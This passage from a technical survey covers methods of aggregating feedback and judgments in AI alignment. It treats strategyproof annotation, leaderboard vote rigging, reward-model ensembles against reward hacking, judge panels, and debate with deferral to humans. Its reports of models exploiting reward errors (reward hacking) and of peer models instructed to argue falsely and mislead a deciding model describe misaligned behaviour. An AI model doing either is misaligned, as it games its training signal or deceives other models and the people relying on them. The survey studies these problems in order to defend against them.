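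The first term shrinks as annotators join, while the second grows. If the number of annotators doubles, each has to label about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term roughly constant, or eight times as many labels overall. The constant also includes a factor of $2+e^{R}+e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, which is about 150 when $R$ is 5. A language model may have thousands of relevant features, so the bounds are unlikely to be informative when annotators label a few hundred pairs each. Kleine Buening and colleagues ran no experiments, so the method's performance on such data is unknown.

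The first term has a problem that more data can't fix, because the method replaces the mean of the annotators' weights, which determines welfare, with the median. The proof assumes that the two converge for any distribution without heavy tails, but they do so only if the population's mean and median are equal. Suppose a feature can range from −1 to 1, 60 per cent of annotators give it a weight of −0.1 and 40 per cent a weight of 0.9. The mean is 0.3, so the best model sets the feature to 1. The median is −0.1, so the method sets it to −1, however many annotators join. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so it also fails to reflect strong feelings that are reported honestly.

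### Voting on each query

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) takes a different route to strategyproofness by letting chance settle disagreements. It assumes that the developer already knows the weights each annotator reports, and it treats deployment as a series of queries, each a choice between two responses. Write $\alpha_z$ for the difference between the two responses' features on query $z$. A model with weights $\theta$ picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)$, and its impact is

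$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

The impact vector $\psi$ records how much of each feature the model delivers on average, compared with choosing at random. An annotator with weights $\theta_n$ gets welfare $\theta_n\cdot\psi$, so the impact vector is enough to compare models. The set of achievable impact vectors is convex, which makes many design problems easier to solve.

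In this setting, a method is strategyproof exactly when each annotator in effect gets their favourite item from a menu that their own report can't change. The median of the five safety-advice answers works this way. The other four reports (2, 3, 5 and 6) give the last annotator a menu of values from 3 to 5, and the annotator gets 5, the value closest to 9. Under the mean, the menu contains every number.

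One family of strategyproof methods settles each query by a vote. These methods use an annotator's weights only to determine which response the annotator votes for, so annotators gain nothing by exaggerating their weights. Extra votes for a response never make it less likely. Under random dictatorship, which belongs to this family, if 70 of 100 equally weighted annotators prefer the first response to a query, the model gives that response 70 per cent of the time.

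A developer can use a single set of weights instead of training 100 models and drawing one at random. The paper proves that a single set can have the same impact as this lottery, exactly in most cases and as closely as the developer likes in the rest. Every annotator then gets the same average welfare as under the lottery, although answers to particular queries may differ.

The same mathematics shows that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to pooled RLHF labels has the same impact as random dictatorship, and is therefore strategyproof, if annotators label without error, the training queries match the deployment queries, and every annotator supplies a fixed share of the labels on each query. This is compatible with the result of Kleine Buening and colleagues because the two concern different ways of using annotators' reports. In impact space, a response that 70 per cent prefer wins about 70 per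 cent of the time, and one annotator can shift the odds only slightly. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise select the policy with the highest estimated reward, so a slight change in the estimates can replace one policy with another. Standard RLHF also trains the model towards the highest reward, and the Borda equivalence makes it manipulable.

Random dictatorship ignores strength of feeling as well. If 99 annotators slightly prefer a response that would badly hurt the hundredth, the model gives it 99 per cent of the time, and the paper proves that the loss of welfare has no upper limit in the worst case. The loss was limited in the paper's four datasets of real choices, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. In those datasets, a weak majority preference rarely opposed a strong minority one. Some of the 2,387 people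 who compared language-model responses would still have been worse off under random dictatorship than under a model that chose responses at random.

The restriction to two responses per query also matters, because the impossibility theorems don't apply to choices between two options. A language model chooses among many possible replies, so the result covers a deployed system only to the extent that its decisions can be broken down into separate choices between two replies.

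### Payments and track records

A developer who wants to account for how strongly people feel could charge them for their influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that when training maximises total welfare and nobody pays, groups can usually gain by misreporting. The classic remedy is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, in which each participant pays the amount by which their report makes the others worse off.

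In the earlier example with two annotators, the first gains ¼ by lying to get $b$ instead of $a$. The lie lowers the second annotator's utility by ½, so the first would have to pay ½ and would end up worse off than if they had been honest. Honest annotators can owe money too. When $a$ wins, the second owes ¼, because the first would have got ¾ from $b$ if they were the only annotator. A developer could pay annotators a flat fee to cover such charges, but the scheme also requires everyone's utility to be measured in money. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

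Hao and Duan use reputation instead. In their model, workers for a service such as a navigation app report how likely one of two statements is to be right, for example that a road is congested. The platform averages the reports, trains the language model on the result and later checks what was true. It then adjusts each worker's weight in future averages according to their accuracy, which gives workers who want influence a reason to report accurately.

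Whether this also makes honest reporting the best strategy depends on how the platform measures accuracy. With squared error, exaggerating raises a worker's expected penalty. A worker who thinks congestion is 70 per cent likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70 per cent and 0.30 for reporting certainty.

Hao and Duan prove that their mechanism keeps workers truthful. They also prove that its regret, the total loss compared with following the most accurate worker from the start, grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. Under the median, regret grows in proportion to $T$, because the median never gives the most accurate worker full weight, even when everyone is honest.

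All this works only if the platform can check reports against a correct answer. Traffic apps can use delayed data from road sensors, but developers have no comparable measurement of how blunt a reply about a medical diagnosis should be. If the platform used agreement with the majority instead, it would penalise honest minorities and encourage everyone to guess what the others will say. Reputation therefore suits factual labels, while disagreements about values need one of the other methods.

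### Strategic and malicious feedback

Strategyproofness protects against people who lie to get a model they like better, but not against someone who wants the model to behave badly, because their honest report is already harmful. Requiring payments doesn't reliably stop such a person either, since they may be well funded and willing to pay.

The more useful measure for malicious feedback is how many false reports a method can withstand. If the annotators who wanted 2 and 3 sentences of safety advice become saboteurs and report 1,000, the median becomes 9, which at least one honest annotator wants. With a third saboteur, it becomes 1,000. A single saboteur can move the mean as far as they like. When honest annotators are closely divided, a few saboteurs can also decide the median, but they can't push it outside the range of honest answers while they are a minority.

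Researchers who study malicious feedback start from different assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe work in which an attacker corrupts a fixed share of the data and the method must perform well whatever the attacker's goal. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests defences that might help against both kinds of misreporting, including rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda and feedback forms that collect more than a choice between two responses.

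These limits also assume one account per person. Someone with 60 of 100 accounts controls the median completely.

### Votes on public leaderboards

This weakness is easiest to see on public leaderboards, where anyone can vote. On Chatbot Arena, users choose between anonymous responses from two randomly chosen models. A high rank is valuable publicity, so developers and fans have a motive to cheat.

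*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes to estimate how many dishonest votes it would take to change a model's rank. It took 696 votes to move the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model to first. Lower down, where models have fewer votes, 381 were enough to raise a model from 129th to 125th. The attacker would have to send many more prompts than votes (about 206,000 for the fifth-placed model), because most random pairings don't include the model they want to promote.

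In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in their own simulations that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. Neither group cast dishonest votes on the real site, so the simulations show how sensitive the ranking is to dishonest votes that get through, but not how many the site's defences would catch.

Both groups warned Chatbot Arena in the second half of 2024. In a note published with the first study in January 2025, the operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. They already had bot protection, limits on how often a user can vote and checks for suspicious users, and they were adding logins and reCAPTCHA. The researchers who worked with the operators concluded that such measures can make an attack much more expensive but can't rule one out, since a rich attacker could hire many people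 to vote. They also tested publishing a slightly altered ranking, which made dishonest voters easier to spot but gave everyone else a less accurate leaderboard.

Rankings can be fragile even when nobody is dishonest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes can change which models rank highest. When the leaders are this close, a change in rank may reflect a negligible change in score. An operator could make cheating less rewarding by giving models the same rank when so few votes separate them.

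## Combining several reward scores into one

A developer who scores responses on several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, can combine the scores with a weighted average, as in the earlier example of the bold and careful replies, or with another function. Four common choices for scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are:

| Function | Formula |
|---|---|
| Weighted mean | $\sum_i w_i s_i$ |
| Minimum | $\min_i s_i$ |
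| Geometric mean | $\big(\prod_i s_i\big)^{1/n}$ |
| Generalized Gini | $\sum_i w_i s_{(i)}$, with $w_1>w_2>\dots>w_n>0$ |

The geometric mean ranks responses in the same order as the product of their scores, which economists call the Nash product. In the Gini function, $s_{(1)}$ is a response's lowest score, $s_{(2)}$ its second lowest, and so on. The largest weight therefore always goes to the criterion the response does worst on. The function becomes the ordinary mean if the weights are equal and the minimum if all the weight is on the lowest score.

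### Three responses under four functions

Suppose three responses have the following scores for helpfulness and harmlessness: A (0.95, 0.15), B (0.50, 0.50) and C (0.70, 0.38).

| Function | A | B | C | Winner | Winner if harmlessness scores double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 | A | B |
| Minimum | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.38 | B | C |
| Geometric mean | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.52 | C | C |
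| Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.49 | B | C |

Doubling every harmlessness score changes the units but not the responses. Only the geometric mean still picks the same response, because the doubling multiplies every response's geometric mean by $\sqrt{2}$. With the arithmetic mean, a developer can undo the change by giving harmlessness half the weight of helpfulness, so a weight means little unless we know the scale of the score it applies to.

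| Function | Strictly monotonic | Pareto optimal | Independent of scale | High score can offset a low one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, positive weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, at a fixed rate |
| Minimum | No | Yes | No | No |
| Geometric mean | Yes, unless a score is zero | Yes | Yes | Partly, but never a zero |
| Generalized Gini | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, at a worse rate |

Strict monotonicity means that raising one score without lowering another always raises the combined score. The minimum lacks this property. If a new draft of C raises its helpfulness from 0.70 to 0.90 and leaves its harmlessness at 0.38, the minimum is still 0.38, so training on the minimum would not favor the better draft. The minimum does satisfy Pareto optimality in the sense used so far, because a response that scores higher on every criterion also has a higher minimum.

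The last column matters most for safety. Under the equal-weight mean, a one-point gain in helpfulness offsets a one-point loss in harmlessness, however dangerous the response already is. Under the Gini weights above, offsetting a one-point loss on the lower-scoring criterion takes a two-point gain on the higher-scoring one. Under the geometric mean, offsetting a halved score takes a doubling of the other. To match C, A would need a helpfulness score of 1.77, which is impossible if the maximum score is 1.

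The geometric mean also has a weakness, because it depends on where zero is. If 0.5 is added to every helpfulness score, A still has the highest mean, but the option with the highest geometric mean changes from C to B. This is a serious problem for Bradley–Terry rewards, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt. The rewards can also be negative, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

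Nash bargaining, the economic theory behind the product, handles this by multiplying gains over a fallback $d$, as in $\prod_i(s_i-d_i)$. The fallback could be the starting model's average scores. Any constant added to a score then cancels, but the choice of fallback can change which option wins. With a fallback of (0.10, 0.30), A is excluded because it is less harmless than the fallback, and B beats C by 0.080 to 0.048. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, prove that a measure based on the Nash product favours balanced gains, whereas an average can improve while one party loses badly. They designed the measure to grade optimisation algorithms, not language-model rewards.

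### Fairness between people and safety in each reply

The Gini function comes from work on fairness between people, and two of its features suit safety less well. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, require a fair function to be impartial, so that swapping two people's scores doesn't change its value, and to reward a transfer from someone better off to someone worse off. Impartiality is reasonable for people but odd for criteria, because an impartial function gives a helpful but dangerous reply scoring (0.95, 0.15) the same value as a safe but useless one scoring (0.15, 0.95).

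A developer also has to choose whether to apply the function before or after averaging. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fairness requires averaging each person's outcomes first and combining them afterwards. Suppose a model gives replies scoring (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. The average scores are (0.5, 0.5), so their minimum is 0.5, but the minimum for each reply is 0. Averaging first makes sense if the two scores belong to two users who take turns. If the second score is harmlessness, a developer should combine the scores reply by reply, because a harmless reply doesn't make up for another that contains a working poison recipe.

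### How training exploits an error in one score

So far the scores have been correct, but a reward model sometimes overrates a response. Suppose D should score (0.30, 0.30), but the helpfulness model gives it 0.90 because it uses bullet points. D now wins under the mean with 0.60, and narrowly under the geometric mean with 0.520 to C's 0.516. B still wins under the minimum, because D's harmlessness score is only 0.30. The minimum doesn't protect against an error in the lowest score, however. If a response that should score (0.90, 0.10) gets 0.70 for harmlessness, it beats A, B and C under all four functions.

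*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning amplifies such errors, and that the amplification grows exponentially as the drift penalty weakens. With a penalty weight of $\beta=0.05$, a response whose score is 0.3 too high becomes about 400 times too likely relative to correctly scored ones.

A developer can train an ensemble, which is several reward models for the same criterion, and combine their scores. If one of five models overrates a response by 0.3 and the others are right, their mean score is too high by only 0.06, and the factor at $\beta=0.05$ falls from 400 to 3.3. Taking the minimum score removes the error entirely, but it also means that a single model can underrate a good response and set its score. A third option subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalises responses whose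 scores differ between models.

### The ensemble experiments of 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared all three in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained ensembles of five smaller models on its labels. In the main tests, each of the smaller models had 44 million parameters. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

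They then generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one the ensemble scored highest, a method called best-of-n. With flipped labels, the mean eventually chose worse responses as the number of candidates grew, but the minimum and the variance-penalised mean did not. In reinforcement learning, even those two declined without a drift penalty. A penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent this, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

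In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and reached a different conclusion from Coste and colleagues. The mean usually performed best or nearly best, and they judged the minimum worse overall. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. On one summarisation task, the more cautious functions did slightly better than the mean with Eisenstein and colleagues' smaller reward models, and most of Coste and colleagues' models were smaller still.

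Taking the minimum also requires a correction that taking the mean doesn't. Suppose one model scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them 0 and 1. The minimum ranks the responses in the same order as the second model. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores would fit its training comparisons equally well, but the minimum would then rank the responses in the same order as the first model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each model to keep its scores for each pair of compared responses centred on zero.

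Their more lasting result is that reward models pretrained separately made better ensembles than models that differed only in the random seed of their final training. The separately pretrained models disagreed more, while the others tended to share mistakes. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by the mean score of a separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting model's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model.

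Even pretraining the ensemble members separately didn't remove the errors they all shared. About 8 per cent of the replies in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the model's replies were. Summaries doubled in length. No way of combining the scores can fix these errors, because all the members make them.

### Later work on ensembles

Developers also wanted ensembles that took fewer resources to train and run. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) shares one network among the members, gives each its own final layer, and uses the lowest of their scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) still describes the extra resources needed for training or running as a common drawback of ensembles. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts an uncertainty penalty from a single reward model's score in best-of-n sampling.

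Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved that if the reward models are independent and their errors average out to zero, the loss from training on their mean shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of models. Quadrupling the number of models therefore halves the bound on the loss. They leave systematic errors to future work, so their result does not cover the bias toward lists, which was systematic.

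Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three combinations from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the members with the lowest scores, but pays more the further the weights move from equal. For $K$ members with scores $r_i$, the worst the adversary can do is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

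As $\beta$ grows, the adversary weakens and the result approaches the mean, while as $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the variance-penalised mean with its multiplier set to $1/(2\beta)$.

That version can go badly wrong with other distributions. Suppose eight of ten members score a response 1 and two score it 0:

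| $\beta$ | Full formula | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.98 |

At low $\beta$, the variance penalty gives a score far below even the most critical member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores aren't enough to estimate the shape of the distribution reliably. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 per cent. They ran no experiments, so the advice is untested.

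They also show that uncertainty alone doesn't imply caution, since a standard Bayesian treatment of the same problem reverses the signs and raises the reward of responses that the members disagree about. Developers have to choose to be cautious, and the reason to do so is that training finds the overrated responses.

Other forms of caution can backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to its starting point during DPO-style training on fixed data can increase reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward) when the model later trains on its own new responses. This finding is about the drift penalty, not the choice between the mean and the minimum, but it is a reason to test a cautious setting rather than assume it's safe.

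### Constraints instead of weights

A developer can also set a harmlessness threshold, reject any response below it, however helpful, and choose the most helpful of the rest. In the example, the choice is A with a threshold of 0.10, C with 0.30 and B with 0.40. Changing the units doesn't affect the choice as long as the threshold changes with them.

A constraint can also select responses that no weighted mean would. If C's harmlessness were 0.33 instead of 0.38, at least one of A and B would beat it under every choice of weights, although neither is better on both criteria. A threshold of 0.30 would still select C.

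Constraints also have drawbacks. Increasing harmlessness above the threshold doesn't raise a response's combined score, so the rule isn't strictly monotonic. A response that scores 0.299 fails while one that scores 0.301 passes, even if the reward model can't measure such a small difference. If every response fails, the developer needs a fallback, such as a fixed refusal. A hard threshold also doesn't help when the harmlessness model gives a dangerous response too high a score.

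In training, the constraint is easier to impose on the model's average harmlessness than on each response. The usual method adds $\lambda$ times the harmlessness score to the helpfulness score, and raises $\lambda$ whenever average harmlessness is below the threshold. This is a weighted sum with a self-adjusting weight. Because the constraint applies only to the average, a reply with a high harmlessness score can offset one with a low score. With an average threshold of 0.30 and no drift penalty, the best model in the example gives A 35 per cent of the time and C the rest. Its average helpfulness is 0.79, compared with 0.70 for always giving C, but each A reply has a harmlessness score of only 0.15.

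Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, object to merging objectives into one score. In their method, CAGE, each objective acts as a player that chooses how strongly to push the model towards its preferred words, up to a limit set by the user's weights. But they prove that the outcome maximises the ordinary weighted sum, minus penalties for drifting from the starting model and for making any candidate very unlikely. Helpfulness can therefore still offset harm, and the second penalty discourages the model from ruling out a dangerous candidate.

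### Comparing the functions on the same task

Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, tested several functions on a language model that edits drug molecules. The model has to improve some properties of a molecule while keeping others, and the molecule's overall structure, roughly unchanged. Each task in this comparison involved three or four properties. The model was a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters that had already trained on examples of the task:

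| Reward | Success rate | Similarity to the original molecule |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean of rescaled scores | 48.9% | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean left the model worse than it was without reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues think it improved on the easy properties and got worse on the rest. Even after each property was put on a common scale within each batch, the arithmetic mean achieved only 9.5 per cent, while a smooth version of the minimum achieved 37.3 per cent.

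The rescaling in the last row puts each score through an S-shaped curve that gives 0.5 when the score equals its target. Scores well below the target come out near 0 and scores well above it near 1, so the curve works like a softened constraint. This is how rescaling can help the geometric mean, even though a simple change of units wouldn't affect its rankings. Gao and colleagues didn't report the arithmetic mean with the same curve, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the final result depends on the geometric mean.

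The test also favours functions that penalise the weakest score, because a molecule counts as a success only if it meets several conditions. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found a different ranking of functions when combining scores for the individual steps of a mathematical solution. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, while the maximum did poorly because one good step can't make up for an error elsewhere. The researchers still chose the minimum, reasoning that a single wrong step invalidates a proof.

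## Choosing among the outputs of several models

When several models answer the same question, a developer can choose among their answers by majority vote (strictly, a plurality vote) or by a ranked vote under a rule such as Borda or instant runoff. In probability averaging, each model gives each answer a probability of being right, and the answer with the highest average wins. A developer can also leave the choice to a single judge model or to a panel of judge models that vote or give scores. In a debate, the models read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds before voting.

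Majority voting and averaging can favour different answers. Suppose two models each give answer A a 51 per cent chance and B 49 per cent, while a third gives A 1 per cent and B 99. A wins the vote by two to one, but B has the higher average probability, 66 per cent to 34. Averaging does better here if the third model's confidence is justified, and voting does better if that model is overconfident.

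### What averaging guarantees

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, call the averaged probability the social probability. If model $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_i(y)$, then

$$P(y)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y),$$

where the weights sum to 1. They prove that this rule satisfies unanimity and monotonicity, and that it limits each model's influence.

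For unanimity, suppose every model thinks A is at least as likely as B. The difference between the averages is

$$P(A)-P(B)=\sum_i w_i\big[\pi_i(A)-\pi_i(B)\big].$$

No term in the sum is negative, so A's average is at least as high as B's.

To show monotonicity, suppose one model raises its probability for A by $\delta$ and doesn't raise its probability for any other answer. A's average rises by that model's weight times $\delta$, and no other average rises, so if A was winning, it still wins. The condition that no other answer gains is necessary, because a model that raises A by one percentage point but also moves 40 points from C to B can make B win.

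For bounded influence, suppose model $i$ changes each of its probabilities by at most $\varepsilon_i$. Each average then changes by at most $\sum_i w_i\varepsilon_i$. In the worst case the leader loses that much and the runner-up gains as much, so the winner is safe if its lead is greater than

$$2\sum_i w_i\varepsilon_i.$$

A faulty model can change a probability by as much as 1. One of three equally weighted models can therefore overturn any lead of less than 67 percentage points, and one of nine can overturn any lead of less than 22 points.

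### How many independent votes a panel contains

The usual argument for adding models is Condorcet's jury theorem. If nine judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If all nine make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured where real models fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

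For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every wrong label and a 0 for every right one, and then calculated the correlation between these records for all 36 pairs of judges. With $k$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of effective votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The average correlation $\bar\phi$ was 0.391, which gives $9/(1+8\times0.391)=2.18$, so the share of judges who are wrong varies from item to item as much as it would with about two independent judges. As the panel grows, the formula approaches $1/\bar\phi$, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would amount to only 2.6 independent votes.

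Kohli found much the same on two other datasets:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a developer can't be sure in advance which judge will be best. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. On MNLI, the panel still beat the average judge, which was right 67.5 per cent of the time, by 4.5 points.

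Shared mistakes also make unanimous verdicts less reliable than they look. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on about one in eleven of them. Kohli simulated independent judges, keeping each judge's pattern of errors at each level of difficulty. The simulation predicted a panel accuracy of about 94 per cent, 22 points above the real panel. Weighting the more accurate judges more heavily, or estimating each judge's error rates from the votes, closed at most 11 per cent of such gaps between simulated and real accuracy.

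Some of these mistakes are open to dispute because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators were divided. A judge could count as wrong while agreeing with 40 of the 100 annotators. Several of the judges, including GPT-4o, are also well behind current models, and newer ones may have more or less in common.

### Debate before the vote

Debate gives models a chance to correct each other, but it also makes their final votes less independent. Wang and colleagues tested it on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten answer options per question. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered each question and then revised their answers three times after reading summaries of the previous round. The accuracies below are simple averages over the eight subjects:

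| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the best single model, answering once | 78.7% |
| Majority vote without debate | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 revising its own answer | 82.7% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 83.7% |

Voting alone added less than a point to the best single model's score. Debate added five points, but DeepSeek-R1 came within a point of debate's score by reviewing its own work, using a third as many model calls. Much of debate's advantage may therefore come from having the models reconsider their answers.

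The best way to choose an answer after several models discuss a question may depend on the task. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) compared voting, a single judge, and consensus, in which the models have to agree. Consensus did better on tests of knowledge, while voting and the judge did better on tests of logic. Having each model draft its own answer first improved the results, and longer discussions made them worse. Kaesberg used Llama 3 models from 2024, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

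Kaesberg also describes earlier experiments with ranked voting, approval voting and cumulative voting (where each model divides a fixed number of points among the answers). The models' votes depended partly on the order of the answers, so the system as a whole does not treat all answers alike, even if the voting rule does. Showing each model the answers in a different random order should stop this bias from always favouring the same answer.

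A debate can also end in agreement on the wrong answer. The three models in Wang and colleagues' test initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (24 per cent) they ended up unanimously wrong. For law questions, the figure was 35 per cent.

One possible cause is social pressure. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one model make the final decision after reading the opinions of five peers, some of which had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most deciding models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. With five, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10 per cent of the time.

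Three peers out of five would also win a majority vote, so the judge model was not necessarily worse than majority voting. But the judge also had its own knowledge, which it often abandoned. Deferring to five peers who agree would be sensible if they were honest and independent, but Kohli's results suggest models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

More capable peers also misled the deciding model more often, and a single dishonest peer did more damage with a longer argument. A developer could limit this by showing the deciding model only short arguments of equal length, although that might remove details needed to spot a mistake. Ko and colleagues mostly used older models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, but they report that a reasoning model was similarly vulnerable.

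### When to ask a person

Since agreement is a poor sign that an answer is right, Wang and colleagues use the averaged probabilities to decide when the system should act and when it should ask a person. Their method, conformal social choice, first needs a set of calibration questions with known answers:

1. Run the debate on each of the $n$ calibration questions and record 1 minus the averaged probability of the correct answer. A high score means that the models thought the correct answer unlikely.
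2. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let $\hat q$ be the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
3. On a new question, keep every answer whose averaged probability is at least $1-\hat q$.
4. If one answer remains, act on it. If several remain, send them to a person as a shortlist. If none remains, ask for a full review.

Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and $\alpha$ is 5 per cent, so the rule uses the 95th score. If that score is 0.80, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 20 per cent. It acts when the probabilities are 85, 10 and 5 per cent, but if they are 70, 22 and 8, it sends the top two answers to a person.

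If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100. The score therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no higher than $\hat q$, in which case the correct answer is among those kept. This holds however badly the models estimate their own confidence. But the 95 per cent figure is an average over all questions, so the system may be right less often than that when it acts. The guarantee also requires the developer to fix the number of debate rounds in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as only one answer remains.

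In the MMLU-Pro test, the three models agreed on 4,020 questions after debating and were wrong on 586 of them, or 14.6 per cent. With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, the method flagged 81.9 per cent of the wrong answers but also 31.9 per cent of the right ones. Acting only on the remaining 2,445 or so answers would reduce the error rate to about 4.3 per cent.

A much simpler rule, acting only when the top averaged probability is at least 95 per cent, does almost as well. It flags 79.4 per cent of the wrong answers and 26.8 per cent of the right ones, leaving about 2,630 questions with an error rate of 4.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantages of their method are the guarantee and the shortlist.

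The results also varied between subjects. In law, the method flagged 97.5 per cent of the wrong unanimous answers but also 95.9 per cent of the right ones, so it sent almost every unanimous answer to a person. In mathematics, it flagged only 11 per cent of the wrong ones. The models were right about 94 per cent of the time there, so keeping a single answer nearly met the 95 per cent target.

The thresholds can also be easy to abuse. On law questions, the system kept any answer with an averaged probability of at least 0.3 per cent. A single model could put a wrong answer on the shortlist by giving it a probability of 1 per cent, so one faulty model could send nearly every question to a person.

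### Panels with a faulty judge

Some judges fail outright. A judge might refuse to answer, give everything top marks or return text that the scoring program can't read. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, describe such failures with Huber's contamination model, a standard tool in robust statistics. Judge $i$ normally gives scores that centre on the true score $y^\ast$, but with probability $\alpha_i$ its scores come from some other distribution, which can be anything. If the faulty scores average $\mu_i$, the mean of $N$ judges is wrong on average by

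$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i(\mu_i-y^\ast).$$

Adding judges doesn't make the mean score less biased if they all fail equally often in the same way. If the true score is 4 and each judge wrongly gives a zero 10 per cent of the time, the mean will be 0.4 too low on average, however many judges there are.

RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the scores. Suppose two judges score a response (4, 4) and (4, 3) on two criteria, and a faulty judge gives it (0, 0). The mean is (2.67, 2.33), while the geometric median is (4, 3). To find the median, a program starts from the mean, weights each judge's scores by 1 divided by their distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeats. Faulty judges can't move the result arbitrarily far as long as they are a minority, which with three judges means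 at most one can be faulty.

Acharya and colleagues tested this on panels of three open-weight models by replacing some of their scores with faulty ones:

| Scores replaced | Typical error of the geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| None | Up to 6.4% higher |
| With zeros, or with scores reversed | Similar, within about 0.3 points |
| 30%, with random top and bottom marks | 1.18 compared with 1.45 |
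| 40%, with values far outside the scale | About 9.2 compared with about 4,951 |

The last row is the least relevant in practice, because a program can reject any score outside the scale. It can also discard unreadable replies instead of counting them as zeros. The row with random top and bottom marks is better evidence for the geometric median, since each of those scores looks valid by itself. When the replacement scores were noisy but right on average, the mean did slightly better.

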